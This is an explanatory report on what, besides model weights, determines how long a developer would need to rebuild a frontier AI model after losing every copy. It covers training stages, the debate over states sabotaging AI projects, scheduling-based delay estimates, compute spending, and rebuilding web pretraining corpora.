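# What Besides the Weights Determines How Long It Takes to Rebuild a Frontier AI Model

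## What goes into a frontier model, and why its loss is discussed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is stored mostly as a very large set of numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well. Anyone with the weights, some software and enough computing hardware can run the model.

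To produce a frontier model's weights, a developer needs text from the web, licensed data, human judgements, practice tasks, tests and a great deal of code. A non-weight artifact is anything, other than learned weights, that a developer stores and needs to make the model. If every copy of the weights were lost, the developer would have to replace any of these artifacts that were also lost, then train the model again. How long that takes matters to states thinking about sabotaging each other's AI projects, and equally to a developer deciding what to back up.

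### From web pages to a released model

Commercial developers describe their training only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, has published the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute has released the data, code, logs and intermediate models. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, well short of the frontier, and took about 56 days to train and evaluate. Its stages nevertheless follow the broad order that commercial developers report.

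Most of the raw text comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away its copies of the web, and OpenAI names it as a source in the summary of GPT-5.5's training content that it published under the EU's AI Act. Many raw pages consist of menus or spam, and the same article may appear on hundreds of sites, so developers extract the readable text, remove near-identical copies (deduplication) and filter the rest for quality. They also add material from other sources. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists public and private datasets, text that other models generated and, in some cases, user data. The Olmo team added academic PDFs, which it converted to plain text with an AI model called olmOCR. Its full pool held 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), from which it drew a mix of about 6 trillion, with some of the better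 documents repeated. The final mix is called the pretraining corpus.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token at every position in the corpus by assigning a probability to each possible token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, the training program computes −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average of these values. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has learned many facts but has had little training in answering questions helpfully.

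Long training runs crash, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint containing the current weights and the optimizer state, which is the running statistics that the update rule keeps about each weight. With both, training can resume from the checkpoint instead of starting over. Ettinger and colleagues completed their base model with two shorter training stages on specialized data. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension used long documents and enabled the model to process about 65,000 tokens at once.

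Post-training is all the training after that. It usually begins with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. The Olmo team's examples include synthetic ones with long worked reasoning. Many developers then turn to preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. They use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Ettinger and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of better and worse answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse, without needing a reward model.

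In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task set by an RL environment, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem, the grader can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding task it can run tests. Open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so the grader is usually another model. Olmo 3's RL training included all three kinds of task.

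Before release, the developer measures the model with an evaluation harness, which is the code, test sets and settings that make a measurement repeatable. By then, the developer has usually already used the harness many times to choose data and settings. Ettinger and colleagues chose their pretraining data by training small trial models and comparing their scores. Small models do no better than chance on some tests, so the team had to find substitute measures that show differences between small models. They also dropped some tests whose scores were mostly noise, and ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Results like these, along with the configurations, logs and data mixtures of earlier training, make up the run record. Without it, a team rebuilding the model would have to repeat the search.

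For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the chain of artifacts runs as follows.

| Stage | Artifacts used | Artifact produced |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and cleaning | Web crawls, academic PDFs, deduplication and filtering code | Dolma 3 Mix (pretraining corpus) |
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, OLMo-core training code | Checkpoints of an early base model |
| Midtraining and long-context extension | Dolmino Mix, Longmino Mix, the pretrained checkpoint | Olmo 3 Base |
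| Fine-tuning on examples | Dolci Think SFT (prompts with worked answers), Olmo 3 Base | Fine-tuned checkpoint |
| Preference tuning | Dolci Think DPO (better and worse answers), the fine-tuned checkpoint | Preference-tuned checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL (tasks), graders, OlmoRL code, the preference-tuned checkpoint | Olmo 3 Think |
| Evaluation | OLMES test suite, the finished model | Scores |

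Each stage from the second row of the table to the sixth produces weights that the next stage needs. A developer who loses only the finished model can repeat the last stage or two, but one who loses all of the weights has to restart from pretraining, or from the first row if the corpus is also lost.

### Sabotage, denial and delay

Most of the public argument about such losses concerns deliberate sabotage. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, might overpower all others, so its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait. The rivals would start covertly and turn to open cyberattack or military force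 if that failed. Because the leading powers could do this to one another, they expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want states to keep the standoff stable, for instance by making clear which projects would provoke sabotage.

People still discuss the idea. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes wants the United States to start preparing for measures up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres.

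The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, answered Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang within weeks with *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence theory distinguishes denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from punishment, which threatens harm so severe that even success would leave the rival worse off. MIRI classes sabotage of an AI project as denial and doubts that it would be very effective. Developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference and could then restart the run or revert to the last good state. The resulting delay seems a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance. Deterring a determined state would require threatening things outside the AI project, which is punishment and carries a much greater risk of war. The essay also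 draws on tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed development but never stopped it, though the essay concedes that the sample is small.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that sabotage would work reliably. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence hold, including an unmistakable trigger and a near-certainty that retaliation gets through, and find AI sabotage weak or uncertain on all seven. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better algorithms and chips do not depend on big clusters in particular places, so with enough time a state could pass today's frontier without such clusters.

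In a 2026 quantitative model of strikes on computing hardware, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, because states keep installing new chips and can give the surviving chips to their leading project. Strikes also cannot undo past progress in algorithms.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, also of the Center for AI Safety, reply to critics that the nuclear comparison sets the wrong test. They argue that under MAIM a state would act on an imminent threat instead of waiting to retaliate after an attack, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter a rival whether or not the saboteur can be identified. They say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since it is meant to hold off the most destabilising projects for "some years", until states can verify each other's conduct. A rival that kept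 racing would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. They also consider current projects badly exposed, because security is lax and powerful states could block the chip supply chain for months or years.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. MIRI holds that sabotage causes only delay, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja want. They disagree about whether the prospect of delay would change a rival's plans, and that must depend heavily on how long the delay is. Losing two weeks to a reverted run would deter nobody, but losing three years might deter a rival whose competitors kept working in the meantime.

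Yet little has been written about how long the delay would last when a developer loses something other than hardware. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the dispute, counts sabotage only if it sets American AI development back by at least six months. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligent United States to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, for a combined probability of about 25%. The second estimate includes a judgement about how much damage would take six months to repair, which Delaney does not break down by what the developer has lost. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI agenda of about 400 research questions, includes the open question of how long an actor would need to reach a given level of model capability from different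 starting points.

A developer can revert a model only if it has a checkpoint from before the damage. Restarting requires no weights, but it does require the corpus, the training code, the graders and much else from the table above. MIRI's essay treats the two as nearly equivalent, which may be true for a developer with good backups. Without them, the difference could be many months of work unrelated to chips.

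### The weight wipe

The clearest way to examine that difference is to imagine a weight wipe, in which a developer loses every copy of its weights, including checkpoints and backups, and has to start over. Its data centres would still work, so the calculation can leave out the dispute over strikes and chip supply. A storage fault or a mistaken deletion would leave the developer in the same position as sabotage. A complete wipe is an extreme case, because developers run popular models on many machines at once and a single surviving copy would make a rebuild unnecessary.

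Besides the main model, the wipe deletes any reward model and any classifier that the developer trained to pick out good web pages, since these also consist of weights. Other artifacts survive as files but are model-dependent, meaning that they need a model either to work or to be recreated. An RL environment graded by a model cannot score anything until the developer finds a replacement grader. A developer can reuse a stored set of synthetic answers, but one that has lost the set needs a capable model to write a new one. Other organisations' models still exist after the wipe, including many, like Olmo 3, whose weights anyone can download, and some of these could serve as replacements.

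The scenario leaves open which artifacts other than the weights survive. If all of them do, the developer can run the same recipe again, but if none do, it has to start from a web crawl with only its machines and what its staff remember. A real loss would probably fall somewhere in between. For example, the training code might survive on one system while years of preference data are lost from another. The rebuild time, meaning the calendar time from the loss until a model of equal ability exists again, depends on which artifacts were lost, how long each takes to replace, and how much of that work the developer can do during pretraining.

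## How to measure what an artifact adds to rebuild time

The time that losing an artifact adds to a rebuild is the delay, meaning how much later the rebuilt model arrives because of the loss. Three other quantities are easy to confuse with the delay, but they don't measure added rebuild time. The original cost is what the developer spent to make the artifact, including failed attempts. The replacement cost is what an equally good version would cost now, which may be much less because the developer has learned what works and because chips and public datasets have improved. The lead time is how long the replacement takes, given money and staff.

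A developer might spend $50 million over two years on a set of practice problems and throw half of them away. If it then lost the set, it might use that experience to commission an equivalent one for $10 million and have it in four months. If the rebuild didn't need the problems until month five, the loss would cause no delay.

Money can't always shorten a lead time either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and spending in AI, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI kept GPT-5 relatively small partly because post-training a larger model would have taken more experiments and high-quality data than the company had time for. OpenAI was then on course to spend about $9 billion in a year on computing for research and training.

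Manufacturers have long had the same trouble judging which missing part would do the most harm. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) modelled Ford's suppliers by removing each site in turn for as long as it would need to recover, then working out Ford's best response. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could fail without any loss of production, while 408 would cause very large losses. Among those 408, the profit at stake had no correlation with what Ford spent at the site. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention. An assembly line without spare stock stops for a cheap part as surely as for an expensive one, and that reasoning applies to AI even though Ford's numbers don't.

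### The delay rule

Project managers work out delays from a schedule of tasks and the order in which they must happen. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines the critical path as the sequence of activities with the longest total duration. That sequence sets the earliest possible finish. Slack, as GAO's *Best Practice 7* defines it, is how far an activity can slip before the finish date moves. For a lost artifact, slack is how long the developer can do without it before the rebuild falls behind. If work on the replacement starts at once, then

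delay = max(0, lead time − slack).

A replacement that arrives within the slack adds no time to the rebuild, and one that arrives later delays the finish by the time it overruns the slack. Suppose pretraining takes three months and post-training starts immediately afterward.

| Lost artifact | Lead time | Slack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed on day one | 2 months | 0 | 2 months |
| Needed only after pretraining | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
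| Needed only after pretraining | 2 months | 3 months | 0 |

The day-one artifact takes half as long to replace as the one with a four-month lead time, yet it causes twice the delay.

Delays from separate losses don't simply add up. If the developer loses both of those artifacts and has enough people to replace them side by side, the total delay is two months, not three. Pretraining starts two months late and finishes at the end of month five, a month after the other replacement is ready, so that replacement adds no further delay.

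The rule also shows which lead times need careful estimates. Simchi-Levi and colleagues compared each site's time to recover with its "time to survive", which is how long Ford could keep going without loss after the site failed. Suppliers can be optimistic about how fast they would recover, so the team calculated survival times first and pressed for better recovery estimates only where survival times were short. Most lead times for AI artifacts are rough guesses too. A guess of "two to six weeks" is good enough for an artifact with three months of slack, but for one needed on day one it leaves a month of uncertainty in the rebuild time.

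### How long pretraining takes

Post-training artifacts have slack mostly because pretraining takes so long, so any estimate of delay has to start by setting a pretraining length. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training of a leading model at about three months. Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days for all the pretraining stages of the larger Olmo 3 model and nine for post-training. A team repeating their schedule would have almost seven weeks to replace the first set of fine-tuning examples.

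Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If the trend has held, a run that took three months in early 2025 would take about five by late 2026. With five months of pretraining, the artifact with a four-month lead time in the table would cause no delay, while the day-one artifact would still add two months.

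However, a rebuild might go faster than the original run. Forethought points out that a developer that doubles its training efficiency can halve the length of a run instead of making a better model, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. After a weight wipe, the developer only wants to regain its old level of ability, and it may have more chips and better methods than it had the first time. A shorter run would leave less slack for the work that follows. Three months is a reasonable round figure between these pressures, and the examples below use it.

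### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that each replacement has its own staff. GAO's *Resource Leveling and Critical Resources* warns that critical-path schedules leave out staffing limits, so one worker can be assigned to any number of tasks at once. Suppose the same engineers must replace both the day-one artifact, which takes two months, and the later one, which takes four. If they start with the day-one artifact, pretraining runs from the end of month two to the end of month five, the second replacement is ready at the end of month six, and the delay is three months. If they start with the later one, pretraining can't start until the end of month six, and the delay is six months. Computing hardware can cause the same conflict, because experiments, data generation and pretraining may all need the same chips.

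An artifact's lead time should run until the replacement is as good as the original, since the rebuilt model has to match the old one. This makes the lead time harder to estimate. If a replacement dataset is ready in a month but slightly worse, the developer has to either improve it further or accept a weaker model. The developer may not notice the flaw until it has trained a model on the data. If a flaw in a day-one artifact is found only after pretraining, fixing it could add another three-month run to the original delay.

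The rule can also overstate a delay. A developer that has recovered half of its corpus can start pretraining on that half while it recovers the rest. It may also be able to speed up later stages, an exception GAO makes for tasks with no slack.

### How much of the original work a rebuild repeats

Lead times depend on how much of the original work the developer has to redo. Most of the computing for a frontier model goes into work other than the training run that produces it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares the cost of the final training runs that produce released models with total R&D computing spending at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

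| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese totals come from documents that the companies published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over.

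Epoch also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For most models it began with the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP) and calculated

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values to see how much the answer could vary. They matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, because spending comes before release.

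For GPT-4.5, Epoch instead multiplied the estimated number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. Its low values (40,000 chips, 90 days, $1.50 an hour) give about $130 million, and its high values (100,000 chips, 165 days, $3 an hour) give about $1.2 billion, so OpenAI's 9.6% share could be much too high or much too low. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes work on them.

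The other 77% to 90% of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that the companies never released. Detailed logs from open projects show a similar pattern. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that final runs accounted for only 18% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (hours of running one AI chip) used to develop and train the Olmo 3 models. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, but more than 91% for every stage of post-training and 97.5% for midtraining and the search for a good data mixture.

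Much of that work produced knowledge, such as which mixture to use, how fast to adjust the weights, and how to reward good answers. A developer that still has its run record already has this knowledge and can go almost directly to the final runs. The 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3 are close to this case, because they include using a recipe the team had developed on smaller models but exclude the research behind it. The developer would still have to search for some post-training settings, because the best ones depend on the particular base model, and a rebuilt one might differ slightly from the old one.

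The saving should be largest where the original work was most novel. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of Moshi, a spoken-conversation model. Developing its fairly conventional language model took about 6.5 times the compute of the final training run, but the ratio was about 40 for the new speech-and-text model built on top. Almost 14% of the compute outside the language model went on debugging and failed runs, which a team with good records would have little reason to repeat.

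Denain and Wu make a related argument that competitors who learn from the leaders what works should be able to match them for a fraction of the cost. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is weak. But a developer rebuilding its own model would be better placed than either company, because it could follow its own notes instead of publications and rumours.

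None of these shares can be read as a share of calendar time. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, reports both compute and time for its small model SmolLM3 in *The Smol Training Playbook*. The main pretraining run used 63% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and its experiments but about half the days (30 of about 62, assuming the phases ran one after another), because the experiments used fewer chips at a time. The two shares can differ much more than this, since a hundred experiments run in parallel use a great deal of compute in a week, while ten small ones can take months if each depends on the result of the last. Forethought estimates that frontier releases are one to two years apart and that a training run takes three months, but developers spend much of the time between releases looking for improvements that a rebuild wouldn't need.

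The shares also measure spending rather than the number of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending. The shares also exclude all costs other than compute. In the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff alongside $183 million on R&D compute. A low final-run share therefore can't show how long it would take to replace licensed text or human judgements.

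OpenAI's figure is also for 2024. The company has since committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, and the split between experiments and final runs may have changed as well. It is safer to rely on the broad finding that final runs took a minority of the spending at three very different companies than to treat 9.6% as OpenAI's current share.

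### Artifacts that depend on a model

A surviving run record is useful immediately, but how soon a model-dependent artifact becomes useful depends on what role the model played.

The time that stored synthetic text adds to a rebuild is easy to measure. Morrison and colleagues report that the Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate and filter training data, more than three times the hours used for all the final runs, though on less powerful chips. The text is now an ordinary dataset, so it survives a weight wipe and its lead time is zero. A developer would have to repeat that computation only if it also lost the files.

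Old scores can't replace a model that serves as a live judge in reinforcement learning, because the judge has to score new answers as they appear. If the judge was the developer's own model, the wipe destroys it.

Such a judge may also have less slack than it seems. Suppose that the developer made it by fine-tuning its main model, that making a new one takes a month, and that post-training needs it as soon as the three months of pretraining end. A month of work would fit easily into three months of slack, but the work can't begin until the new base model exists. The judge therefore adds a full month. To cover such cases, the rule needs a starting date:

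delay = max(0, earliest start + lead time − date needed).

Here the delay is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 month. A judge that the developer could start building on day one would add no delay, because 0 + 1 − 3 is negative.

If another organisation's model can do the judging, a developer that loses its judge can have a substitute running within days, either by downloading a model with public weights or by renting access to a commercial one. The substitute may rate longer answers higher or miss errors that the old judge caught, so the developer has to adjust the substitute's instructions and compare its verdicts with stored ones. The developer can do this while pretraining runs, because the work doesn't require the new base model. If the substitute is much weaker than the old judge, it may be unable to tell a good answer from an excellent one, and the rebuilt model may then fall short of the original. Renting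 adds the risk that the owner changes the model or forbids its use in training a competitor.

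## Pretraining text from the public web

Most of a pretraining corpus comes from public web pages that a developer could scrape again. Whether scraping is enough to replace the corpus depends on whether the developer has lost the raw crawl, the cleaned corpus or the recipe. The raw crawl consists of pages as a crawler saved them, with their HTML code, menus and advertisements. The cleaned corpus is the much smaller body of text that the model learns from. The recipe consists of the filters, duplicate-removal rules and mixture weights chosen to turn the crawl into the corpus. Mixture weights set how much of the training text comes from each kind of source. A developer that still has the cleaned corpus can start pretraining without the raw crawl or the recipe.

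A developer who needs to scrape the web again can download Common Crawl's old snapshots or crawl the live web. Each snapshot holds the pages from one round of crawling, so a developer can download a page as it stood in 2015. A live crawl returns only what site owners publish today and let crawlers fetch. More bandwidth and processors will speed up the download, but they can't recover a page that its owner has taken down.

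### From raw pages to a cleaned corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Hugging Face built FineWeb, its open English corpus, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The team's program skipped web addresses on a blocklist, extracted the main text from each page's HTML, and kept the pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English. Simple rules then removed pages with too much repetition or too little ordinary prose, leaving about 36 trillion tokens. Using the text that Common Crawl had already extracted would have saved work, but test models trained on it did worse because it contained too much boilerplate, such as menus.

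The next step removed near-identical copies. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the team used a method called MinHash, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers. A program breaks the page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of sequences the two pages share, divided by the number that occur in either, the chance of a match is

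1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Two pages with *s* = 0.5 match about 5% of the time, and two with *s* = 0.85 match about 99% of the time. This step removed 16 trillion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues then compared better and worse samples of text to find more filtering rules. One rule removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Another removes a page if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, which usually means it is a menu or a product list. The team also used rules from an older corpus called C4, but left out the most effective one, which deletes every line without closing punctuation. That rule alone would have removed about 30% of the text.

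A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only text with educational value. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Hugging Face had a large language model score half a million snippets, then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to imitate the scores.

| Stage | Tokens left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, English only, basic quality rules | 36 trillion | – |
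| Near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 44% |
| Further quality rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 25% |
| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 91% |

Filtering and deduplication remove most of the raw crawl. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with about 250 billion pages and kept less than 4% of them. Filters for language, length, repetition and spam left 38.7 billion pages. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates with MinHash reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted long passages that recur across different pages, which removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole pages.

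### How long the download and cleaning take

Common Crawl's archive comes to roughly 10 petabytes of compressed files. The time to download it is

time = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second.

The download takes about nine days at 100 gigabits per second, a speed a large data centre can sustain, and 93 days at 10 gigabits per second. Amazon hosts the archive, so a developer with a slow connection could rent processors in the same data centres, clean the pages there and download only the result.

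If there are 250 billion pages to clean and each takes one processor core a tenth of a second for all the steps, cleaning takes about 7 million core-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 cores and six days on 50,000. The time per page is a guess and could be off by a factor of three either way, but the developer can use more machines if the guess is too low. A training server typically has around 100 ordinary processor cores alongside its AI chips, so about 500 servers would provide 50,000 cores, and many servers would be idle after a weight wipe. Quality classifiers add little time. Hugging Face used about 6,000 GPU-hours to score all of FineWeb, which is six hours on 1,000 chips.

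If the developer already has the recipe, two to six weeks is a reasonable lead time for the corpus, including some time for finding mistakes. Any delay in preparing the corpus delays pretraining, but the developer can start training on the first snapshots while it cleans the rest. A three-month run uses about a ninetieth of its text each day, so if cleaning takes 29 days, it will stay well ahead of training. This could reduce the delay before pretraining to a week or two. But if the developer discovers a bad filter in the second month, that filter will already have affected the weights.

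A developer could also download a public corpus. FineWeb is about 44 terabytes, which takes about ten hours to download at 10 gigabits per second, and the Olmo 3 data is public too. So even a developer with no crawl, corpus or recipe of its own could have trillions of tokens of decent English text within a day. Commercial developers don't release their corpora, so outsiders can't measure how much worse a frontier model would be if it were trained on FineWeb instead.

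### Losing the recipe

The recipe is by far the smallest of the three artifacts, consisting of some code, a few dozen thresholds and a table of weights, but it is the hardest to work out again. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 trial models to choose FineWeb's filters, using about 80,000 GPU-hours. A developer with 1,000 chips could do that much computing in less than four days, but many of the experiments depended on earlier ones. For example, the team couldn't test its later filters properly until it had settled how to remove duplicates.

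The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on the result hardly improved. In the oldest snapshot, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the deleted nine-tenths, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many snapshots, so deleting every repeat removes a lot of good text. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

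Ettinger and colleagues instead removed duplicates across snapshots, then deliberately repeated the documents that their classifier rated highly. Both approaches produced good models, which suggests that several recipes can work. But the steps within a recipe have to fit together, and a team that remembered only half of its old recipe could easily fill in the rest with steps that don't fit.

A team must also search for the best share of each kind of text in the mixture. For Olmo 3, the team trained many tiny models on different random mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted test scores from the shares, and used it to pick the best mixture. About 76% of the final text came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The whole recipe would fit on a memory stick, but without a backup copy, a team that starts from published recipes and partly remembers its own might need one to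 three months to work it out again. There is no recorded case to check that estimate against.

### Deleted pages and machine-written ones

Common Crawl can't replace everything, because commercial developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. If OpenAI lost the pages that GPTBot had gathered and Common Crawl had missed, it would have to visit the sites again. A faster connection wouldn't speed this up much on some sites, because their owners ask crawlers to wait between requests. With a ten-second wait, crawling a site with a million pages takes about 116 days.

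Many pages would also be gone from the web. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that a quarter of nearly a million pages sampled from Common Crawl's 2013 to 2023 archives were no longer accessible by October 2023. For pages from 2013, the figure was 38%. Common Crawl had copies of these missing pages, so the developer would permanently lose only pages that it alone had saved.

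Newer pages can't fully replace old ones either, because so many of them are machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl in 2025 and classified about half of those published since late 2024 as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of models learns from the previous one's unfiltered output, the models gradually stop producing rare material.

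So far the web hasn't obviously got worse as training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran Hugging Face's educational classifier on 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015. On average, 8.3% of tokens scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu before 2022, and 9.7% have since then. This is somewhat reassuring, though the classifier may just give high scores to the tidy explanatory style in which chatbots write. A developer that wants text from before the spread of chatbots can still get it from Common Crawl, which records when it fetched each page. A new crawl can't reliably provide such text, because owners may have used chatbots to rewrite old pages.

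### Pages closed to crawlers

Site owners can also leave a page online but ask crawlers to stay away. They usually do this with robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they shouldn't fetch. A crawler that ignores the file still receives the pages. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested AI crawlers on their own websites. Most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt, and ByteDance's was the only major crawler for training data that didn't. To block a crawler, a site has to refuse the connection, either on its own server or through a network company such as Cloudflare.

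Estimates of how much of the web has opted out range from under 1% to over 25%. They usually start from a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains whose text appears in three open training corpora. As Chowdhury recounts in *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the corpora's tokens in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. Longpre and colleagues also counted domains, and found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 that supplied the most text and on 3.4% of a random sample.

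Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 websites that ranked among the 100,000 most popular in every month from October 2022 to October 2024 and always had a robots.txt file. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports the largest count of ordinary sites. Lawenda tried to visit every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl and reached 3.4 million.

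| Study | Sample | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Three training corpora, April 2024 | Tokens under robots.txt restrictions | Over 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,551 largest stable sites, October 2024 | Sites fully closed to at least one AI crawler | 12–14% |
| Liu and colleagues | 37,904 other popular sites, October 2024 | Same | 8–10% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million sites, September 2025 | Sites fully closed to GPTBot | 10.6% |
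| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top thousand sites, September 2025 | Same | 25.2% |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries, October 2026 | Sites with any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Big sites hold far more text than small ones and opt out more often. Suppose that two of 100 sites hold 10% of the text each and the other 98 share the rest equally. If both large sites and one small one opt out, 3% of the sites have closed, but about 21% of the text has. Popularity has a similar effect. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a widely used popularity ranking opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

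The choice of sample also affects the numbers. Liu and colleagues left out sites without a robots.txt file, which can't opt out this way, so their shares are higher than they would be for all popular sites. Lawenda's are probably too low, because Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt and sites that block it mostly drop off any list made from its data. To check, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak national registry. Of the reachable ones, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the opt-outs.

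For a rebuild, the share of good text that is now blocked is a more useful figure than the share of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 addresses from each FineWeb-Edu release, all on the million most visited domains. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those pages. A developer that crawled the pages again and obeyed robots.txt would lose that text. A developer that downloaded the old snapshots would still have it, because Common Crawl saved the pages before the owners blocked them, and would miss only what those sites have published since.

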